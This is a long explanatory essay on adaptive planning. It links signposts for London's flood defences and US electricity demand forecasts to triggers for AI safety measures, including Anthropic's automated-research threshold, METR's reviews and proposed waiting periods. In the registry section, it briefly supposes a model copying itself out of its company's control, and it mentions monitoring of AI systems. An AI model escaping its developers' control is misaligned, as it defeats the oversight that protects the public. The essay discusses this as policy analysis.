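London's flood defences have an adaptive plan that has already been revised. The Environment Agency published the plan, Thames Estuary 2100, in 2012. It allowed for about 90 cm of sea-level rise this century, and its designers had also tested it against much higher water. The agency monitors ten indicators, including the sea level, the condition of the river walls and how often the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, closes to protect the city from storm surges. It reviews the whole plan every ten years.

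After the first full review, the agency moved the deadline for raising the walls upstream of the Barrier from 2065 to 2050. As the sea rises, the Barrier has to close more often, and engineers want to keep closures below about 50 a year to leave time for maintenance. With higher walls upstream, it can stay open during smaller surges. The agency also plans to decide by 2040 what will protect London after about 2070, which leaves 30 years for design, consent and construction.

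The revision came in 2023, 27 years before the new deadline, so the signposts worked as intended. But changing a date takes little effort, and we don't yet know whether London will pay for the walls.

A more recent example comes from Con Edison, New York City's electricity utility. After Hurricane Sandy flooded its equipment in 2012, the company designed new defences to withstand a 1-in-100-year flood plus one foot of sea-level rise and a two-foot safety margin. Its *Climate Change Vulnerability Study* (2019) found that sea-level rise would reach one foot sometime between 2030 and 2080. A fixed schedule for the next upgrade could therefore be decades too early or too late, and the study recommended watching signposts instead. Britain applies the same principle when it commits only the next year's spending on transmission projects.

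### Lead times for a grid and for AI

An adaptive plan works only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to build < time until the change bites

In the city from the first section, annual peak temperatures vary by 1.5°C around a mean that rises by 0.3°C per decade. A new transmission line may take ten years to plan and build. In that time, the chance of passing the old 1-in-10-year peak rises from 10 to 14 per cent, an increase that a reserve margin can probably absorb.

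Detecting the trend is the slow part, because a planner who has only the city's own annual peaks must wait about 49 years for the trend to reach twice its standard error. Planners don't have to wait that long to know that the warming is real, since they already know it from physics and the global record, so a signpost for a local climate trend is mostly useful for correcting the estimated rate.

For AI, a tenfold increase in the time horizon takes 23 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, 13 months if it doubles every four, and 12 months at the latest rate of one doubling every 3.6 months. Detecting a change in the trend takes up much of that time. After a switch from a seven-month to a four-month doubling, the gap between the horizon and the old trend grows by about 0.11 doublings a month. The uncertainty in METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a standard deviation of about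 0.95 doublings, so a single estimate that uncertain would not show the change clearly until 18 months after the switch. Four independent estimates from around the same date, each with the same uncertainty, would show it after nine months. METR's study of Anthropic had a similar lag of 13 months, since it dated the faster progress to October 2025 and came out in November 2026.

The table compares some responses with the growth in time horizon while they were under way.

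| Response | Time taken | Growth at a 7-month doubling | Growth at a 4-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay to a training run | 6 weeks or more | 1.1-fold | 1.3-fold |
| California's Senate Bill 53 on AI safety, from introduction to taking effect | 12 months | 3-fold | 8-fold |
| NERC's extreme-temperature standard, from FERC's order to its approval | 20 months | 7-fold | 32-fold |
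| The EU's AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 40 months | 52-fold | 1,000-fold |

None of these laws and standards was an emergency measure, and governments can move faster when they have to. These times also exclude most compliance work, which for the AI Act continued long after it entered into force.

Because the time horizon grows exponentially, its trigger has to be a fraction of the limit. If H* is the horizon at which a safeguard must be ready, L the lead time and d the doubling time, the trigger is

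H* × 2^(−L/d)

The safeguard in the previous section's example takes twelve months to build and must be ready when AI can do month-long projects, or about 160 hours of work. Its trigger is 49 hours if the doubling time is seven months and 20 hours if it is four months. For a law that takes two years, the triggers are 15 hours and 2.5 hours. METR's first estimate of GPT-5's time horizon, in August 2025, was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On the faster trend, legislators would have had to start around then, when few people would have thought month-long projects were close.

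Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments revise the assumptions behind long timelines once AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own or has substantially automated more than half of AI research. The first of these triggers may be only months away, since the time horizon is about a working week. Sarma and colleagues also warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s, and recommend tracking several indicators continuously. That would speed up detection but would not shorten the law's lead time.

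### Anthropic's threshold

AI companies already use triggers. One of Anthropic's is in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company plans to take as its models become more capable. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that a company can reach the policy's threshold for automated research either by having a model that could replace all of its research staff at a competitive cost, or by a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have at the earlier rate.

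The doubling counts only if AI plausibly caused a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. A doubling caused only by extra staff or computing power would not count. The policy applies if Anthropic should "observe or expect" such a doubling, so the company need not wait for it to happen.

Evidence about the threshold had been a problem before. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. The report relied partly on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since, but it asked for more leading indicators, which are measures that change before the overall trend does.

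In its next risk report, in August 2026, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of two. SiliconANGLE reported that the company was "less confident in this assessment" than before. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company did not plan to release one of its strongest internal models, but it was not slowing development in general.

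The unpublished version was less reassuring. Its central estimate was a factor just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to the unpublished version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators.

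Readers of the public report could not have known how close the figure was to 2, because "less than 2" could mean 1.97 or 1.2. A planner would prepare very differently for those two values.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that the company had crossed its threshold by then. Zinner adds that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, read the wider assessment of progress up to October and concluded that Anthropic now appeared to be past the threshold.

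Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its filings for investors show its position changing within about two weeks. On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. On 9 November it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. Zinner points out that both judgments can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

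Reaching the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The policy describes plans to record all critical AI development activity and have AI search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or other AI systems. The policy also includes ambitious security research and more systematic tests of whether models behave as intended. Anthropic has stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In Haasnoot and colleagues' terms, the company has a trigger and some contingent actions, but the most demanding actions depend on what its competitors do.

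### The training delay

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

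Outside estimates of its effect are much smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, puts the median delay to dangerous capabilities at two to three days, though he thinks the model behind this figure slightly underestimates the delay. Research continues during the six weeks, so the company can still improve its algorithms, and can use its existing models to help.

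Anthropic gains six weeks to improve the security around its next model before that model exists, but the world gains only three days before somebody has dangerous AI. The six-week figure is the relevant one for protecting one company's model from theft, but it would be a mistake to count on six more weeks for passing a law.

Amodei also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to develop the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. There are two sets of estimates of how much a waiting period would help if companies kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress.

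| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months for 60–90 days | About 3.5–5 months for 60–90 days | 126 days |

Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the effect is limited because researchers keep using the best model already in service during the wait, and that model is only slightly worse than the new one. They contrast the result with the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide.

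The two sets agree well, but they are not independent, because both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling. The project had earlier forecast a less than 4 per cent chance of the acceleration METR found. The ranking of the measures is probably more reliable than the number of days, because the ranking follows from whether research continues and with which models.

### Why the signal was hard to read

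The threshold is a factor of two, and METR's main estimate was 1.9, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With errors of that size, METR would have needed an estimate of about 2.6 to be 95 per cent sure that the true factor was above two, or about 1.5 to be equally sure that it was below. Estimates between those values are ambiguous, and the August and November figures were both near the middle. METR's estimate also changed with its choice of data and method, so the real ambiguous range is wider.

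A noisy signpost can still be useful if planners decide beforehand whether they would rather act too early or too late. For a threshold of two, the safe choice would be to act at an estimate of 1.5 and accept some false alarms. Mowshowitz's article of 9 November notes that Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more about six weeks earlier, in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. With a trigger of 1.5, the company would have had to act by late September.

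The condition in Anthropic's trigger about causes is harder to check than the one about speed. Lorica reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought other factors had probably mattered more than AI in late 2025. A temperature trigger can be checked without knowing why the air is warm, but checking Anthropic's requires an explanation of the acceleration, and much of the evidence for that is private.

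Anthropic described its redactions in METR's report as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Openness can help rivals, but secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a threshold has been met. The Environment Agency also judges its own triggers, but this worries few people because anyone can read a tide gauge. Anthropic owns the data and decides whether it has met the threshold, even though finding that it has could mean extra work and a slower pace. Mowshowitz noted in August, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, that the trust overseeing the company could have asked for an outside review of the report but had not. METR's later access was a substantial improvement, although Anthropic had the right to redact what METR published.

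A trigger based on expectation avoids some of the delay, because by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is months old. Grid planners use climate projections for the same reason, rather than wait 49 years for a local trend. But they can inspect the projections, whereas Anthropic has not published which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. Zinner notes that forecasts for future models were among the redacted material. If the company filed a dated forecast with an outside evaluator, someone could at least score it later.

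### A registry of responses

Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect what everyone should do if prevention fails. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have internal triggers, but cloud providers, governments and rival companies may not know what would happen if one were reached, and might first discuss it during a crisis.

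Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write a library of scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's control but cannot improve itself. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file an if-then plan for these scenarios, stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans, look for gaps and conflicts, and update the scenarios after drills and real incidents. It could publish the scenarios while keeping the plans confidential.

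To discourage empty promises, companies might post bonds they would lose if they failed to act on their own triggers. Companies with good plans could receive lighter regulation or access to public computing resources.

Companies have reasons to resist fixed triggers, which limit managers' discretion and reveal their priorities to competitors and regulators. The company also bears the burden of acting, while the benefits go to everyone. Mengesha also acknowledges that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax the standards, and that missed signals let harm build up.

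The registry would mainly shorten the time it takes to decide. In 2020, Britain's Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act within a week, partly because officials had already drafted a bill for an influenza pandemic. The draft helped even though it was written for a different virus.

Detection would remain a problem, because someone would have to establish that a company had reached the trigger before anyone could take its bond. A bond tied to a doubling of progress would have led to the dispute over 1.97. Bonds would work better with events that outsiders can confirm, such as a model's escape or the start of a training run above a stated size. The proposal is also untested, and Mengesha presents it as tentative.

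### Acting before the signal

Waiting for a signpost is worthwhile only if it is likely to appear in time. Suppose that a safeguard costs 1 unit whenever a company builds it, that there is a 30 per cent chance of needing it, and that needing it without having it costs 20. Building now costs 1. If the signal arrives in time with probability q, and there are no false alarms, the expected cost of waiting is

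0.3 × (q × 1 + (1 − q) × 20)

At q = 0.9 this is 0.87, so waiting is slightly cheaper than building now. At q = 0.7 it is 2.0, twice the cost of building now. The two options cost the same when q is about 0.88. A signpost that works four times out of five (q = 0.8) would be too unreliable here, although it might be excellent for a decision with smaller losses.

Lifland makes a much stronger case for acting early. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project want to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. They think learning how to make superintelligent AI safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. If it does take that long, no trigger set at a future capability level can leave enough time.

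Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that it would delay large benefits and risk letting authoritarian states build advanced AI first, and he believes companies can build AI safely if they slow down enough. The disagreement over a pause is partly about how long the safety work will take and partly about whether rivals would stop too. Better measurements of AI progress would not settle either question.

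For less drastic measures, planners can start the slow parts of the response early. The Thames plan sets land aside for a possible new barrier long before anyone has to decide whether to build it. A government could likewise draft emergency powers, train inspectors and test secure data centres now, then decide whether to use them when a trigger is reached. That would cost far less than a pause and reduce the lead time from years to perhaps weeks. It would not help if, as Lifland believes, the response first needs years of research that nobody has yet done.

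## Electricity demand forecasts, from the 1973 break to AI data centres

When the exponential growth of electricity demand ended in 1973, planners took about nine years to adjust their forecasts. They now also have to forecast the growth of AI, because data centres account for most of the expected rise in North America's peak demand. Since the 1970s, planners have found ways to reduce the cost of a wrong forecast, but there is little sign that their forecasts have improved.

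### The end of 7 per cent growth

For decades before 1973, American electricity demand grew by about 7 per cent a year, doubling every ten years, and world demand grew about as fast. According to BNN Bloomberg (2021), an old UN forecast assumed growth of just over 7 per cent a year until 1975, and its figure for that year was only 7 per cent too low. After 1975 its assumed growth rate was almost two percentage points too high, so its figure for 2000 was almost 49 per cent too high.

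The oil embargo of 1973 pushed up energy prices, and American electricity demand grew by only about 3 per cent a year in the 1980s. NERC had published a national forecast every year since 1974. *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future* (Nelson, Peck and Uhler, 1989) describes how these forecasts were too high and how NERC lowered its forecast growth rate every year. On a chart, the successive forecasts spread out like a fan. The rates below come from *Analysis Examines Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand*, a brief from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL).

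| Year of forecast | 1977 | 1979 | 1981 | 1983 | 1985 | 1987 | 1989 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly growth over the next ten years | 5.7% | 4.7% | 3.4% | 2.8% | 2.2% | 2.1% | 1.9% | 2.0% |

Demand that grows 5.7 per cent a year rises by 74 per cent in ten years, compared with 34 per cent at 3 per cent a year. A utility that built for the 1977 forecast would therefore have had about 30 per cent too much capacity by 1987.

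Noise in the data does not explain such a long delay. If growth normally varied by 2.5 percentage points from year to year, a fall from 7 to 3 per cent would have been more than twice its standard error after only two years. It was harder to tell whether the slowdown would last. National Economic Research Associates' *NERC summary load forecasts*, a study of the forecasts from 1974 to 1983, points to an unexpectedly slow economy. It adds that forecasters may have expected high prices to be temporary, or may have underestimated how strongly customers would respond to them. Forecasters can correct a mistake about prices by putting new ones into the same model, but they need a different model if they misjudged how customers respond.

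Extending a trend line avoids such questions. In 1972 the US Department of the Interior assumed that the country's total energy use would keep growing by 3.6 per cent a year, and so forecast 201 exajoules for 2000. Actual use that year was 105 exajoules. In a Berkeley Lab news release, one researcher complains that such forecasts "discourage searches for underlying driving forces".

Coal and nuclear plants took around ten years to build, so in the 1980s utilities were still paying for plants they had ordered based on the old forecasts. In Washington State, a public consortium started five nuclear plants, finished one, and in 1983 defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds. The economists Lyon and Mayo later found that between 1981 and 1991 state regulators refused to let utilities charge customers for about $19 billion of investment in power stations. Shareholders bore that part of the loss, and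 customers paid for much of the rest through their bills.

These losses changed what utilities built. According to Hudson's *Analysis of Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand* (1993), utilities were building few new coal plants by the early 1990s and counted on gas turbines, which they could add quickly when demand appeared. They paid customers to use less at peak times and gave factories a discount for accepting interruptions. Many also had a new reason to forecast low, because a high forecast invited regulators to press for new plants. NERC expected growth of 2 per cent in 1992, although the recent average was about 3 per cent.

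NERC had also begun to publish ranges. It gave an 80 per cent chance that peak demand would grow by 0.7 to 2.9 per cent a year from 1991 to 2001. Hudson was sceptical because the range excluded the 4 per cent that NERC had forecast about a decade earlier.

Forecasters kept making mistakes in both directions. Around 2000, Oil & Gas Journal's *Revamping forecasts, NERC concedes it underestimated demand* reported that NERC was changing its methods. A few years later, according to Power Magazine's *Demand Growth — and Reliability — Are Still Supply-Limited*, NERC warned that demand would far outgrow the planned power stations. American demand then hardly grew for over a decade. PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, set a summer record of about 166 GW in 2006. *PJM anticipates new peak demand record as heat wave tests power grid* (DiGangi, 2026) reports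 that this record still stood at the start of July 2026, when PJM thought a heatwave might break it.

### From computing power to electricity

AI forecasters count computing operations, but grid planners need to know how much power a data centre will draw. For one training run, the average power is

P = C / (E × T)

where C is the number of operations, E is the number that the site performs per joule of electricity, and T is the length of the run in seconds. Take a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4. Suppose that it lasts 100 days, on chips that each perform 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and draw 700 watts. The company then needs about 116,000 chips, which draw 81 MW. But chips use only about 40 per cent of the power in an AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. With cooling, networking and everything else, the site draws about 200 MW.

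Growth rates combine in the same way. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute is growing fivefold a year. Hardware becomes about 1.4 times as efficient each year, and Epoch AI estimates that training runs also become about 1.4 times as long. The power needed for the largest runs should therefore grow by a factor of 5/(1.4 × 1.4), or about 2.6, each year.

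Training runs cannot keep getting longer, though, because beyond about nine months a company would do better to start later with improved chips and algorithms. Epoch AI expects runs to reach that length around May 2027, with a 90 per cent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, power would have to grow 3.6-fold a year to keep compute growing fivefold, or compute growth would slow to 3.6-fold a year if power stayed on its old path. Forecasters can anticipate this structural break and know its cause, but they don't know which of the two trends will change.

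In a 2025 white paper with EPRI, Epoch AI allowed for slower growth in the length of AI training runs and forecast that the power drawn by the largest runs would grow 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year. At that rate, the largest run in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW, though the paper did not establish that anyone could supply that much.

Large training runs are only part of the load. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that AI's power was split about equally between training, experiments and inference (running finished models for users). Chip sales are a better guide to the total. At the end of 2025, the world's AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 GW. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Because chips also become 1.4 times as efficient each year, the power they need grows about 1.8-fold. If total capacity grew at the same rate, it would pass 500 GW by the end of 2030,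 more than the average electricity use of the United States today.

Hardly anyone forecasts that AI data centres will need 500 GW in 2030, though Epoch AI's white paper called more than 100 GW plausible. The difference between the two figures comes from a judgment about when exponential growth will slow, and utilities got that kind of judgment wrong after 1973.

### What planners expect from data centres

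AI's electricity demand depends as much on how people use it as on the number of chips. According to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a summary of a 2026 report by the International Energy Agency, the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. But generating a video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. Mytton (2026), in *AI data center energy in 2026*, points out that an agent can break one problem into many calls to a model without a person asking for each. A forecast of electricity demand therefore includes an implicit forecast of what AI will be able to do.

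The IEA expects the world's data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025. A year earlier it projected almost the same amount for 2030, 945 TWh, and growth in 2025 matched that projection. Investment has since surged, but the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) explains that equipment shortages limit how fast companies can build. The match in 2025 is weak evidence for a five-year projection, since data centres already under construction largely determine the next year's growth. Other forecasts have done worse, including one quoted by Brookings of nearly 1,050 TWh by 2026, more than twice the IEA's figure for 2025.

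For the United States, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, project 649 TWh in 2030, up from 192 TWh in 2024. The researchers, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, multiply the expected number of servers and AI chips by the power each will draw. They then change one assumption at a time:

| Change in assumption | Use in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Companies install 15% fewer AI chips | 578 TWh |
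| AI chips last four years instead of five | 590 TWh |
| Companies install 15% more custom-designed AI chips | 664 TWh |
| Servers that run finished models are busier and draw more power when idle | 782 TWh |

Combining all the low assumptions gives 521 TWh, and combining all the high ones gives 843 TWh. Every scenario continues current trends. Smith and colleagues left out technological breakthroughs, market shifts and shortages of grid power because they had no data to quantify them. A planner who took 521 to 843 TWh as the full range of possible outcomes would repeat the mistake that Hudson saw in NERC's 80 per cent range.

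The laboratory's previous edition, from 2024, has held up so far, partly by luck. Actual use in 2024 was at the bottom of its range, because companies had installed fewer chips than the data then suggested. Analysts have since cut their forecasts of 2030 chip shipments by as much as half, but they also expect larger chips that draw more power. These revisions nearly cancel out, and the new projection for 2028, 464 TWh, is in the middle of the old range.

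The Berkeley and IEA projections are hard to reconcile. The world's data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, roughly 220 TWh of it outside the United States. If both projections for 2030 were right, data centres outside the United States would use only about 300 TWh by then. The IEA's 2025 report put American use in 2030 at about 430 TWh, a third less than the Berkeley figure. The two teams use similar methods and differ mainly in how many chips they expect companies to install.

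Grid operators care more about peak demand than about the yearly total. In January 2026 NERC forecast that summer peaks would rise by 224 GW over ten years, up from 132 GW in its previous forecast, according to Power Magazine's *NERC Warns Long-Term Grid Reliability Risks Mounting from Surging Demand, Lagging Resources*. That is an increase of 24 per cent, or about 2.2 per cent a year, and Utility Dive reports that new data centres account for most of it. A few years ago NERC expected growth of 0.6 per cent a year, and its successive forecasts are now forming a second fan, this time opening upwards.

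PJM's *Planning*, part of its 2025 annual report, forecasts that the summer peak will rise by about 70 GW to 220 GW within 15 years. Data centres would add as much as about 30 GW between 2025 and 2030.

National growth is modest so far. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) expects electricity use to rise by 2 per cent in both 2026 and 2027 (Walton, 2026, *Solar generation expected to grow 21% this year, 18% in 2027*). Growth is more obvious in Texas, where *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs* (DiGangi, 2026) describes six weeks in which the average peak was above the 2023 record. In the Berkeley report, Smith and colleagues put data centres at 11.8 per cent of American electricity in 2030, which may be too low. They use a NERC forecast in which all other demand grows by 24 per cent in six years. If total use instead grew at the EIA's rate of 2 per cent a year, the 649 TWh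 for data centres would be about 14 per cent of the total.

Comparing forecasts in GW with forecasts in TWh also requires an assumption about how much of their connection capacity data centres use. Smith and colleagues assume about half on average, so they convert 649 TWh into 148 GW of grid connections. *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW* (Walton, 2026) reports a forecast of 118 GW for 2030 and 207 GW for 2033. Data centres would use over 1,000 TWh if they drew 118 GW all year, far more than in the Berkeley projection, but about 520 TWh if they drew half of that on average, which is less than in the projection.

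### Requests that may never become demand

Much of the expected demand exists only as requests for a grid connection. A developer may ask several utilities to connect the same project and then choose the fastest, so adding up the requests counts some projects more than once. The IET, a British engineering institution, reports that 140 proposed data centres in the UK could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand.

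Planners can discount each request:

expected load = Σ (capacity requested × chance of completion × share of capacity used at the peak)

Suppose that a utility has twenty requests of 500 MW each, that each project has a 40 per cent chance of completion, and that a finished site uses 70 per cent of its connection at the peak. The requests total 10 GW, but the expected load is 2.8 GW. If the projects succeed or fail independently, the actual load will probably be within 1.5 GW of that. But they all depend on the same AI boom. In the extreme case developers complete all of them or none, so the load is either 7 GW or zero, and the average is a poor guide to what the utility should build.

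PJM now uses a standard process that requires utilities to supply evidence of how likely a new load is and when it will arrive. Asking developers for money is probably a better filter, because they know more about their own plans than the utility does. In July 2025 Ohio's regulator approved rules under which a large new data centre must pay for at least 85 per cent of the power it signs up for, for up to 12 years, even if it uses less. The list of requests at the utility AEP Ohio then shrank from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid* reports that special tariffs for large customers are spreading to more states.

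Another approach is to connect a data centre sooner if it agrees to use less power when the grid is short. FERC has approved a service of this kind in the central United States. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) cites an estimate that the American grid could find room for 76 GW of data centres if, at the right times, they cut their annual use by 0.25 per cent, the equivalent of about 22 hours at full power. Ostrovsky adds that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy. Hudson observed in 1993 that some factories had apparently accepted interruptible contracts because they never expected an interruption. If AI companies think the same way, the flexibility may disappear once the grid needs it often.

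Utilities can also build in stages, because companies fill data centres with servers gradually. A utility might build a substation and one line now, and add a second line only when actual demand passes an agreed level. This works only if the second line can be finished before demand exceeds the capacity of the first. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, but the IEA's 2025 report gave four to eight years for a new transmission line in advanced economies.

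Utilities adopted gas turbines after the 1970s as a quick way to add capacity. Orders rose by 70 per cent in 2025, and turbines are now in short supply. They can be delivered quickly only while factories have spare capacity, which runs out when many utilities and AI companies respond to the same forecast. Some American developers plan to build their own gas plants, which would reduce the risk to other customers. But the IEA estimates that these developers need 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than their demand, and work has started on only about a fifth of the projects.

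### Who pays for a wrong forecast

If planners build too little, everybody on the grid may suffer. A study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator, reported in *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* (DiGangi, 2026), includes a worst case in which PJM has a shortfall on more than 13 days a year, over 100 times its planning standard of one day in ten years. PJM could spare households some of these shortfalls by cutting off data centres first, and in July 2026 it had approval to do so as a last resort.

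If planners build too much, the cost to other customers depends on the contracts. Smith and colleagues assume that AI chips last five years, whereas a power station may last forty. If AI companies needed much less power in the 2030s, they would lose chips they would soon have replaced anyway. A 12-year contract like Ohio's covers less than a third of the power station's life, so other customers could have to pay for the rest unless new demand appeared.

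Forecasts can also raise bills before anybody builds anything. PJM's capacity market pays power stations for promising to be available in a future year, and PJM uses its demand forecast to decide how much capacity to buy. Howland (2026), in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs so far*, reports that wholesale costs rose by 46 per cent to $56.7 billion in the year to date. Data centres' 9 per cent share would be about $5 billion. Ostrovsky notes that some observers blame PJM's forecasts more than actual demand from data centres. Prices rose much less in Texas, which also has many data centres but relies less on forecasts to set prices. This suggests that PJM's reliance on forecasts may have raised prices, but the two markets differ in other ways too.

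New demand does not always raise electricity prices. Between 2020 and 2025, prices often rose less than the national average in the states with the most data centres, because the fixed costs of the existing grid were spread over more sales. The risk of higher prices is greatest where a utility has to build new capacity for customers who may not arrive. In September 2026 the US House of Representatives passed a bill to improve demand forecasts. EPSA, which represents competitive power producers, welcomed the bill in *Better Load Forecasting Essential to Meeting Data Center Demand, Protecting Ratepayers* (2026). These producers have their own interest in how much others build.

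### Evidence for and against borrowing

Fifty years of demand forecasts support the planners' methods for limiting losses more than their methods for predicting growth. The forecasts were too high after 1973, too low in the 1990s and too high again after 2007. Quick-to-build plants, contracts and interruptible supply are useful whether a forecast is too high or too low. Forecast errors could have larger consequences for AI. A decade at the wrong growth rate left a utility with perhaps 30 per cent too much capacity, whereas the wrong doubling time can make a forecast of AI time horizons off by a factor of six in two years.

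Contracts are harder to apply to AI forecasting. A data centre developer that must pay for unused power has a reason to be honest about its plans. Nobody signs a similar contract for an AI that can complete month-long projects by 2028, so forecasters of AI capability have no equivalent way to separate serious expectations from speculation. Orders for chips and power indicate how much compute companies expect to use, but reveal little about what the resulting models will be able to do.

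Grid data can still help with the compute part of an AI forecast. If the power available for the largest training runs grows 2.2-fold a year, hardware becomes 1.4 times as efficient each year, and runs stop getting longer, training compute can grow only 3.1-fold a year instead of fivefold. This limit does not depend on the past trend in compute, but it would not have helped predict Anthropic's recent acceleration, which METR did not attribute to faster growth in training compute.
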